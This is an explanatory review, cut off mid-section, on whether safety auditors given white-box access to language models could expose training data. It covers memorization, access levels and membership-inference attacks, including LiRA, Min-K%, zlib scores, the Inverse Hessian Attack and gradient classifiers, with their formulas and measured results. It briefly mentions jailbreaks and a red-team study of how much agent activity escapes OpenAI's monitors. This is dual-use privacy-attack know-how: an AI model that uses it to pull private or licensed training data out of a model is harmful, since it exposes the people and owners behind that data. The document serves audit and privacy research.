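# Can Safety Auditors Expose Training Data Through White-Box Access to AI Models?

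## What auditors can be given and how training data can escape

In an AI safety audit, an outsider examines an AI model or its developer, the company that trained the model and holds the training data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the practice as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, and they want it to be based on deep access to information that the public does not have. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, deep access can include the numbers inside the model. The training text shaped those numbers, and they preserve parts of it word for word. Some of the training text is private or belongs to other people.

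So the access that makes a safety audit stronger may also let the auditor see the model's training data. Whether it does, and how much more it reveals than any customer could learn by prompting the model, depends first on how a model comes to store text.

### How a model learns and what it keeps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In training, the developer's software takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and scores the predictions against the real text. The score is the loss. For a passage x of N tokens it is

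ℓ(θ; x) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

the average, over the passage, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Certainty about the right token costs nothing, while a probability of one in a thousand costs about 6.9. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that determine every prediction.

Weights stay fixed while people use the model. Activations do not: they are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular input. The gradient has one entry for each weight, and that entry is the rate at which the loss on some text would rise if the weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction,

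θ_new = θ_old − α ∇ℓ(θ_old; x),

where α sets the size of the step. Real training systems average over a batch of many passages and rescale the step, but the principle is the same. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. After the long first stage on general text come shorter stages, known as post-training, on smaller and more carefully chosen material such as model conversations written by paid trainers.

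Training loss falls whether a model learns a rule or memorizes a passage, since both raise the probability of the right token. Models mostly learn rules because they have little capacity for anything else. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured that capacity by training models on random bits, which have no patterns and can only be memorized. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper's example of current practice is a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the text's size on disk. This estimate extrapolates from smaller models, and text compresses well, so the true fraction could be several times greater, but it would still be small. An auditor cannot extract a whole pretraining dataset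 from the weights, because the weights do not store most of it.

Models are more likely to memorize some training examples than others. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), exact reproduction often comes from heavy duplication of particular examples or from overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new text. Models also memorize some passages that appeared only a few times in training, and the reason for this is less clear.

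Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the reason in Pythia, a family of models whose training data and checkpoints are public. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Then they split the change in a passage's loss at each training step into a part due to the passage itself and a part due to everything else in training. The key quantity is a cosine that measures how well a change to the weights lines up with the change that would help the model predict the passage. A positive cosine means the step improves the prediction, one near zero means it makes no difference, and a negative one means it undoes some of what the model had stored.

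In the one-billion-weight model, memorized passages that occur more than five times in the data had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates. The figure was around 0.25 for memorized passages that occur five times or fewer, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorize. Updates from the rest of the training data worked against the frequent passages, so the model seems to have retained them only because they kept recurring. Other updates were, on average, at right angles to the rare passages and hardly interfered with them, so a handful of exposures was enough for the model to memorize them. Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 passages of each type and simulated the updates rather than replaying the original training, so this mechanism is plausible but not settled. It still matters for privacy because rare passages are the more worrying ones. An address that appears on one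 page may be secret, unlike a software licence that appears on thousands of websites.

Memorization also starts early. The losses on memorized and other passages diverged within the first 1,000 steps, less than one percent of training. An auditor who receives only an early checkpoint may therefore already have some of the memorized text.

An auditor can't assume that a model memorized whatever it outputs. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can correctly answer an addition problem that wasn't in its training data, and that people can coax a model into outputting almost any string. A plausible phone number in an output might be memorized, or it might be ten digits in the usual format. To distinguish these cases, Morris and colleagues count as memorized only the information a model holds about a passage beyond what general knowledge of such text would supply.

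### What an auditor can receive

Most discussions of audit access use terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. This is enough to check, for instance, whether known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) still work. Such tests can reveal failures but can't prove there are none, because no finite set of inputs covers every possible one.

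Grey-box access adds some internal values, commonly the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a model would begin a dangerous answer once in a hundred thousand attempts. Auditors would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to estimate that rate from outputs alone, but the probabilities let them estimate it far more quickly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list this kind of direct estimate among the benefits of grey-box access.

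White-box access lets an auditor use a model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset). Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, and may find no difference in the cases tried. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics at all, which is much better evidence against sycophancy than a list of cases with no difference.

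A developer can also let the auditor run such analyses through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. An auditor could use it to fine-tune a model on a few harmful examples and see whether dangerous abilities that safety training had suppressed come back. OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked in roughly this way. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, copying the weights is the only thing that requires full white-box access. The choice between the two therefore affects the risk of theft much more than it affects testing. Remote access does less to protect training data, because several attacks use activations and gradients, which are available for analysis under both arrangements. But someone with a copy of the weights can keep attacking the model for years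 with nobody watching.

The last category, "outside-the-box" access, covers documents, source code, internal test results, and the training data itself. Some audit tasks require the training data. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Other tasks need the documents but not the data. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers examined how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They had access to the internal codebase and the monitors' prompts and configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much agent activity escapes monitoring, and access to the model's gradients would have been little help with that.

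Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes training data. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it and cites Casper and colleagues, although they exclude it. Under the glossary's definition, white-box access exposes training data trivially, because the developer has handed it over. The older definition is more useful here because it leaves open what the weights, activations and gradients reveal by themselves. Charnock and colleagues also treat training data separately, grading disclosure from a list of excluded topics and sources at the lowest level to controlled querying of the datasets at the highest. However, their highest package of access combines white-box access with the fullest disclosure, so an auditor who has it can already query the datasets and has less to gain from attacking the model.

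### How the data gets out, and to whom

Training data can reach an auditor if the developer shows it, the auditor finds it by accident during ordinary work, or someone attacks the model to recover it.

Developers now more often show training data to auditors deliberately. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four outside organizations that will examine the company's models from within. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which assessors may receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" and more, depending on the task. Staff at one of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, may review a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. When a developer shares data this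 way, withholding gradients does not protect the data the auditor is already reading.

Auditors can expose training data by accident. An auditor who samples fifty thousand outputs to look for advice on making weapons may also collect a stranger's home address. The auditor may never notice the address, which then stays in a log file. More testing makes such accidents more likely, but it is also what people want from an audit.

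Security researchers have studied attacks more than any other way training data can escape. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) sort threats by direction, between data and models, and list three families of model-to-data attacks. Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training set. Training data extraction gets the model to reproduce memorized text. Model inversion reconstructs data from a model's outputs or internal representations. Wang and Luan stress that attacks enable one another. For example, someone who copies a model by querying it can then attack the copy to recover training data.

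The risk depends as much on who receives the data as on the route by which it escapes. An honest auditor sees what the developer shows and what turns up by accident, and attacks the model for data only if the audit calls for it. Even so, Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest auditor has the same permissions and can use them to mount an attack, perhaps under cover of a legitimate test, since a program that collects gradients for a safety study looks much like one that collects them to recover text. An outsider who breaks into the auditor's systems can get only what the auditor keeps there. A thief who steals a laptop with a copy of the weights gets everything that white-box access can give, but one who steals a laptop with only a summary report gets very little. A measure that works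 against one of these people can be useless against another. For example, a confidentiality agreement restrains an auditor who has a reputation to lose but does not restrain a thief.

### The data at stake

Developers describe their training data in broad terms. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that grades AI companies on openness, quotes OpenAI's account of its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI says it trained them on public internet text, data from third-party partnerships, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The center gave this description a zero for explaining how OpenAI acquires its data, but it is enough to distinguish several kinds of harm.

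Public web text contains personal data, such as names, phone numbers, and old forum posts about an illness. If a page is still online, an auditor who sees its text in a model's output learns little that a search engine would not show. The harm is greater if the person it describes has had the page taken down, because the model may then be the only place the text still exists.

User conversations were never public. People type medical questions, legal troubles and their employers' source code into chatbots, and a verbatim leak can harm them directly. With sensitive collections, merely confirming that a record is present can cause harm. If a developer trained a model on an addiction clinic's files, showing that a named person's file was among them would reveal the diagnosis even if none of the file's text leaked.

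Exposing copyrighted or licensed works can weaken the developer's position in a legal dispute. The auditor could usually buy the work, so the text itself reveals little, but proof that it was in the training set is evidence for an author who sues. Casper and colleagues think auditors may need to see training data to judge whether the developer used it lawfully. An exposure that harms the developer in this way may well serve the public.

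Leaking post-training data harms the developer commercially. These datasets are small, expensive and written or selected for a purpose, and they reveal how the developer shapes its model's behavior. Charnock and colleagues warn that full disclosure could expose curation methods and safety training that competitors could copy or attackers could exploit. Brundage and colleagues list proprietary training data and model weights among a developer's sensitive assets, and note that privacy law and trade-secret protection restrict who may see such assets.

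### Added exposure

A model with a hundred million users leaks some of its training data to them whether or not anyone audits it. Decisions about auditor access should therefore depend on the added exposure, meaning what an auditor can learn about the training data beyond what an ordinary user of the same model could learn. In a hypothetical case, a determined user can extract 1,000 memorized passages from a public chatbot, and an auditor with the weights can extract those and 200 more. The added exposure is 200 passages, and denying the auditor access would protect those but leave the other 1,000 as exposed as before. Passages differ greatly in sensitivity, so a count alone doesn't measure the harm. But if an auditor can extract many passages and only a few of them are beyond a user's reach, the large total is a poor argument for restricting audits.

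How much exposure an audit adds depends on what ordinary users can already access. If the developer has published the weights, every user already has white-box access, so giving an auditor the same weights adds no exposure. An internal-only model has no ordinary users, so anything the auditor learns is additional exposure. Transluce's agreement covers at least one such model. The added exposure also can't be determined from the name of the access level. Charnock and colleagues classify the right to query a model without its safety training, or with its filters switched off, as black-box access. An auditor with that right sees only outputs, but might obtain memorized text that the public version would not output.

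Auditors can also be compared with the developer's own staff. Some employees can already read the training data, and the developer accepts the risk that one of them will leak it. Casper and colleagues argue that legal duties like those of financial auditors could reduce the risk from auditors to about the same level. They add that employees may even pose the greater risk of leaking unwritten know-how, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another. The evaluation company Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), called for outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Its own agreement with OpenAI, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), places six people inside the company for four months under narrower rules. Those six might see much more than ordinary users do, but they add only six people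 to however many staff can already read the data.

Both baselines are needed. Comparing auditors with users shows how much risk the audit adds, and comparing them with staff helps to judge whether the developer already tolerates a risk of that size. The staff chosen for comparison should have access similar to the auditors', since an engineer who tunes the data pipeline sees different files from an accountant in the same building. Casper and colleagues also doubt whether, without outside legal structures, developers could hold visiting auditors to protective rules as firmly as they hold employees. The staff comparison also does little to justify showing auditors a user's conversation if the user agreed to let one company read it and was never asked about a second.

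## Membership inference from a model's outputs

Membership inference reveals less than any other attack on training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a paragraph of text, and learns only whether the developer trained on it.

### The membership game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines a successful attack through a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set from a larger population of records, trains a model on it and flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set (a member), and on tails, one from the same population that is not in the training set (a non-member). The attacker receives the record, can query the model, and guesses how the coin landed. An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time, so any better result must come from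 information in the model.

That last step holds only if members and non-members come from the same population. Researchers who train their own models can easily arrange this. It is much harder with a commercial model whose training data is secret, which makes several impressive results doubtful.

### How attackers score a text

Almost every attack computes a score for the record and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss. Training lowers the loss on training text, so a low loss suggests membership. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A weather report full of stock phrases will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a list of surnames will have a high one.

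Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe several corrections for this. One is to subtract the loss that a second model, the reference model, has on the same text:

ℓ(θ; x) − ℓ(θ_ref; x).

If both models find the text easy, the difference is close to zero. The reference model should have trained on similar text but not the same text, and such a model is hard to find because developers all collect the same web pages. A cheaper correction divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program, since repetitive text compresses well. The Min-K% score ignores the easy tokens altogether. It averages over S, the k percent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability:

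MinK(x) = −(1/|S|) Σ_{i in S} log p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens the model predicts very badly, and training on the text improves those predictions. All these scores require token probabilities, so they need grey-box access but not the weights.

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, works out what the loss on this particular record should be in each case. The attacker trains many imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on random halves of a pool of data. About half of the shadow models will have trained on record x and half will not. The attacker fits a normal curve to the results of each group on x, and then compares how well the two curves explain s, the target model's result on x:

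Λ(x) = p(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(s | μ_out, σ²_out).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group. Suppose the loss on a paragraph averages 2.8 among shadow models that trained on it and 3.0 among those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.8, the ratio is about 7.4, so this loss is about 7.4 times as likely if the model trained on the paragraph as if it did not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, no test with the same false alarm rate can detect more training members than a test based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes that these numbers are normally distributed within each group.

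The drawback is the amount of compute required. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their experiments, which was practical because a small image classifier took them six minutes to train. Training 256 copies of a frontier language model to find out whether it was trained on one paragraph would be impractical.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is practically useless. Average accuracy was also misleading in a real test on an image classifier, where the loss threshold was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently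 labelled as members, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognizing non-members, but attackers usually want to identify members.

Most studies of language models report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over thresholds that no attacker would use, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. This is the share of members the attack finds when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, say, 0.1% of non-members. On a small language model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia text, LiRA found 1.4% of members at that setting, while an attack using the plain loss found 0.1%, no better than chance.

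Even this figure does not give the chance that a flagged record is really a member. That also depends on π, the share of members among the records tested:

P(member | flagged) = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)).

Suppose an attack has a 5% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, and 1% of 100,000 candidate records are members. The attack flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so a flagged record has about a 34% chance of being a member. If half of the candidates are members, the attack flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, and the chance rises to about 98%. A flag can therefore be weak evidence of membership or near proof, depending on how the attacker chose the candidates. In either case, the lack of a flag is little evidence that a record is not a member, because the attack misses 95% of members. When half of the candidates are members, an unflagged record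 still has a 49% chance of being one.

### Attacks on pretraining data

Duan and colleagues ran five attacks against Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The members came from the Pile, Pythia's public training dataset, and the non-members came from text that the Pile's creators had held back. The AUC was below 0.6 for almost every kind of text. The exception was code from GitHub, with scores up to about 0.72. Across the whole Pile, the best attack on the largest model reached an AUC of 0.558.

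Duan and colleagues gave two explanations. Pythia's developers trained it for little more than one pass over a huge dataset, so a single text left little trace. Non-members also overlapped with the training data. In held-back Wikipedia articles, 32.5% of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in that data. This overlap makes a "non-member" result less reassuring. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training texts, the attacks often classed the altered copies as non-members more firmly than they did real non-members. Yet a leak of an altered copy would reveal nearly everything in the original.

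These attacks may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA with a lot of compute. They trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on public web text, and used 128 shadow models per attack. In the main test, they trained each model for one pass on 20 tokens per weight, a common training setup.

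| Weights in the target model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So pretraining data leaves a faint but detectable trace, with no steady trend as models grow. For the 140-million-weight model, half of all records in the pool were members. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores, 713 were members, so 29% of the attack's most confident guesses were wrong. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, evidence this strong would have raised the chance of membership to about 2.4%. Many individual guesses could also flip if Hayes and colleagues retrained the model with the data in a different order.

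The attack became much stronger when the model trained on the same data repeatedly. Against a 140-million-weight model, its AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass over the data to 0.797 after the tenth. Records that the model saw late in training were more exposed than early ones, and the most exposed records tended to be long. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for attacks that use less compute in the same setting. But their largest model is tiny by current standards, and the figures in the table are too irregular to extrapolate from reliably.

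Two benchmarks from 2026 tested the attacks that need less computation more carefully. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a checkpoint from late in Pythia's first pass over its training data. Text used in training before the checkpoint counts as members, and text used after it counts as non-members. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, so both groups come from the same population. On models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none of the six attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5. Wang and colleagues did not run LiRA because of the computation it requires.

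In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion weights and fully public training data. The best average AUC was 0.68, and the simple zlib score was among the attacks that reached it. On pretraining data alone, zlib scored 0.59. Even that may be slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues tried to get clean non-members by discarding those that shared many 13-word sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues had shown that a similar filter can raise scores by itself, because the remaining non-members are unusually unlike the training data. On biomedical papers, their filter raised the AUC of Min-K% from 0.512 to 0.792. Shi and colleagues matched the vocabulary of members and non-members, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

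### Why fine-tuning data is more exposed

Attacks on fine-tuning data work considerably better. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compare the model before and after fine-tuning. In a typical experiment, they fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights for three passes over 10,000 texts, then tried to distinguish those texts from others in the same dataset.

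They first measured how much fine-tuning had lowered the loss on each of 10 million tokens. The average reduction was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, a real but small difference. The largest reductions were useless for detecting members because they occurred on technical terms common to members and non-members throughout the dataset. A few such terms can dominate a text's average and hide evidence of membership.

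Their attack therefore counts votes. It slides a window a few tokens wide along the text and, at each position, checks which model has the lower loss inside the window. Each window where the fine-tuned model has the lower loss counts as one vote for membership, however large the margin, so an extreme token can't dominate the result. The final score combines the votes from windows of several widths. Across eleven datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%.

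Fine-tuning data is more exposed partly because the datasets are small and developers often make several passes over them. The model is also trained on this data last, and Hayes and colleagues found that records used late in training were more exposed. If the original model is public, the attacker can also use it as an almost ideal reference model. Its loss measures how hard a text was to predict just before fine-tuning, so the attacker doesn't need to train shadow models.

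But not all data from the later stages of training is equally exposed. In Shi and colleagues' test, the zlib score had an AUC of 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training and 0.67 on post-training data. They attribute the differences to the type of data, since curated mathematics problems were far easier to detect than anything else. A developer who trains once on millions of conversations probably exposes each one much less than Chen and colleagues did by training three times on 10,000 texts. An auditor or developer needs to know the size of the dataset and the number of passes to judge the risk.

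### Tests that never query the model

Some of the highest scores in this field come from attacks on models whose training data is secret. Researchers then have to guess which texts were in it, often from their dates. A Wikipedia article from before 2017 is probably in the training data, and one from 2023 cannot be if the model is older. But anyone can distinguish the two groups by reading the articles.

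*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how serious this problem is. Its "blind" tests look only at the text, without querying a model, and they beat the best published attacks on all eight benchmarks examined. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that uses the Wikipedia dates above, the best attack found 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Checking whether the text mentioned a date from 2023 or later found 52.3%, and a simple classifier that counts words found 94.7%.

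Narrowing the gap in dates helps but may not be enough. Another benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with those from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a phrase tied to a conference deadline. A blind test still slightly outperformed the best attack, although both found fewer than 3% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

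A review, *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), found that studies throughout the literature, particularly black-box ones, still use datasets assembled after the fact, and that mismatched groups of members and non-members inflate accuracy and AUC. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise concludes that reported success on language models is largely an artefact of how researchers chose the two groups.

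Blind tests do not cast doubt on all the results above. Hayes and colleagues split their data at random, and Chen and colleagues took their non-members from the same datasets as their members. Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues ran blind tests on their benchmarks and got AUCs of about 0.5, as a sound benchmark should give. The recent results on proprietary models are more open to this doubt.

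*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes an attack on models that return only text. For each word of a passage, the attack gives the model all the preceding text and asks for the next word ten times. It estimates the word's probability from how often the answers match it or come close in meaning, then combines the estimates into a likelihood for the passage. It repeats this with known members placed before the passage, and again with known non-members, and compares the results. On the WikiMIA-25 benchmark, the AUC was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack found 67%, 37% and 22% of members, respectively.

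Niu and colleagues report no blind test of this benchmark, but there is a strong hint that it would fail one. They ran ReCaLL, an older attack that puts known non-members in front of the passage, against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, and it had an AUC of 0.96 on WikiMIA-25. On Wang and colleagues' matched texts, it scored between 0.49 and 0.50 against Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, since Duan and colleagues found only slight gains from larger Pythia models. More likely, the benchmark's members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training. For example, putting recent articles in front of a passage could make the passage easier to predict if it is also recent.

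The three proprietary models got different scores on the same texts, so the attack measures something about the models. That could be memorization, but a model that knows more about older events might produce the same pattern. The sample is also too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. It has at most 120 non-members, so six false positives amount to a rate of at least 5%.

Niu and colleagues tested 240 short passages using only the access an ordinary user has. They sent about 240,000 requests to each model, at a cost of $78 to $267 per model, or roughly $0.30 to $1.10 per passage. An auditor who can see token probabilities can compute a passage's likelihood in a single run. Grey-box access therefore makes likelihood-based attacks cheaper and more precise, but an ordinary user can already attempt them. Attacks that use gradients or activations need deeper access.

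### When membership is harmful

Revealing that someone's record is in a dataset like the addiction clinic's files is enough to harm them. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack on such data violates privacy if it reliably identifies even a few people, however many others it misses. A model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its patients' notes carries the same kind of risk, and it also meets the conditions in which attacks work best. The attacker still needs text close to what is in the notes, which a former employee or an insurer might have but a stranger usually would not. A positive result is much stronger evidence of membership when the attacker tests only people already suspected of being patients than when they search a whole city, because a larger share of the people tested are members.

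For most public web text, membership reveals almost nothing. People already assume that large models train on Wikipedia, so confirming that one article was included harms nobody. Membership also doesn't mean that an attacker could get the text out of the model. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 members, and even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership scores can still help an attacker pick out memorized passages from text that the model has already produced.

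People may care more about whether a model trained on information about them than whether it trained on a certain page. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test for this by giving a model a few clues about a person, asking questions in several ways and comparing the answers. Their AUC for people was as high as 0.97. Their theoretical argument assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone absent from its training data, which is doubtful because a model can often guess a nationality from a name. A score this high should also be checked with a blind test, to see whether the clues alone distinguish people in the training data from people absent from it.

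Copyright disputes usually concern a whole book or archive, which is easier to test than a single passage. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only when the attacker tests many documents together. The arithmetic supports them. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 means that the average member and non-member differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. That difference is almost useless for judging one paragraph, but when scores are averaged over 1,000 independent paragraphs, it is more than five times the standard error.

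Averaging strengthens a bias just as much as a real trace of training. If the comparison text is newer than the disputed book or differs in style, averaging over 1,000 paragraphs will reveal that difference clearly without showing whether the model was trained on the book. An author would need comparable text that the developer certainly never had, such as unpublished chapters from the same years.

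## Whether internal access makes membership inference stronger

The attacks described so far use only a model's outputs or, at most, its token probabilities. For several years, many researchers believed, largely because of a theorem, that access to gradients, activations and weights did not make attacks stronger, although one would expect it to.

### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, worked out what the best possible membership attack would be. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different sets of weights. They assumed that training produces the weights θ with probability

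P(θ | z_1, …, z_n) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σ m_i ℓ(θ, z_i)).

Here the z_i are candidate records, m_i is 1 for records in the training set and 0 for the rest, and T sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, weights with a lower total training loss are more likely, and any two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

Now hold the rest of the training set fixed and compare the case where record z_1 is in it with the case where it is not. The two formulas differ by a single factor that involves the weights, exp(−ℓ(θ, z_1)/T), so

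log [P(θ | z_1 in) / P(θ | z_1 out)] = (τ(z_1) − ℓ(θ, z_1)) / T,

where τ(z_1) is roughly the loss on this record that is typical of models that never trained on it. The weights matter only through the loss on the record. An attacker who knows that loss and has a good estimate of τ would therefore gain nothing from gradients or activations.

The "black-box" attacker in the theorem sees the loss on the correct answer, which for a language model requires token probabilities. The theorem therefore compares grey-box with white-box access, and does not imply that a customer who sees only text can infer membership as well as an auditor with the weights. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still calls black-box attacks "nearly as effective as their white-box counterparts", and gives this as one reason for leaving white-box attacks out.

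### Why ordinary training breaks the argument

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating the weights after each small batch of data. The formula above applies to a special kind of training in which the steps shrink towards zero and the programmer adds specially designed noise. In ordinary training the steps do not shrink towards zero, and the noise comes from which records randomly fall in each batch. This noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply, so two sets of weights with the same training loss can have different probabilities. Besides the value of the loss, the corrected formula contains its gradient and curvature, which an attacker needs the weights to compute.

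Suri and colleagues turned this result into the Inverse Hessian Attack. It compares two points: the weights at which training would settle with the record included, and those at which it would settle without it. If the model's actual weights are closer to the first point, the record is probably a member. The attacker can estimate this without training either model:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the loss on the record, and G, the gradient of the average loss on all the other training records.
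2. Compute the Hessian H, a matrix that holds the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights and so describes its curvature.
3. Multiply both gradients by the inverse of H, which converts them into distances and directions in the space of weights.
4. Combine the results. Leaving out two very small terms, the score is

score = ℓ(θ; z)/(1 + β) − (1/α) [ (1/n) ‖H⁻¹g‖² + 2 (H⁻¹G)·(H⁻¹g) ],

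where n is the number of records, α is the step size and β is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. The bracket is proportional to the difference between the squared distances to the two points. It is negative when the weights are closer to the point that includes the record, so a high score suggests membership.

The main test used a network with 32 hidden neurons, or about 22,500 weights, that sorted shopping records into categories. The attack had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 7.5% of members, while LiRA found 1.0%. The attacks performed similarly on two sets of small images, with LiRA ahead on one. The two attacks often flagged different records. On a smaller version of the shopping data, each found a little over a fifth of members at a 5% false positive rate, but the published agreement rates imply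 that both attacks found only about 8% of members in common.

The attack requires more computation and more knowledge of the training data than is realistic for a language model. The Hessian of the shopping network has about 500 million entries, and a model with a billion weights would have a Hessian with a billion billion. An approximation avoids storing the matrix, but it took 85 seconds per record on the same small network. The attacker must also know every other training record, and an auditor who already had most of them would have little need for the attack. When the attacker knew only a random 90% of those records, the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 19.1% to 4.2% on the smaller shopping dataset. With 80%, it fell to 1.6%, below LiRA's 2.8%.

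The extra knowledge doesn't explain the whole advantage. When Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to an attack that uses only the loss, it reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for their own attack, so access to the weights did help on this small network. Their theory is harder to apply to language models because it assumes that training has settled near a minimum. A language model that has seen most of its data about once may never settle, and developers usually train such models with more complex methods than the one they analysed. Suri and colleagues leave open how much the best white-box attack outperforms the best black-box one.

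### Attacks on language models

Practical white-box attacks are simpler. The attacker collects texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be, computes the model's internal values for each, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr did this in 2019 with the gradients and activations of image classifiers. Suri and colleagues later described their attack as not significantly better than one based on the loss, while *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it highly effective.

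Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CheckMIABench, adapted the method to language models. A gradient with a billion entries is too large to train a classifier on, so they measured the gradient's size at each layer in three ways, giving at most 1,170 numbers per text. They trained the classifier on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members and tested it on 2,000 more of each.

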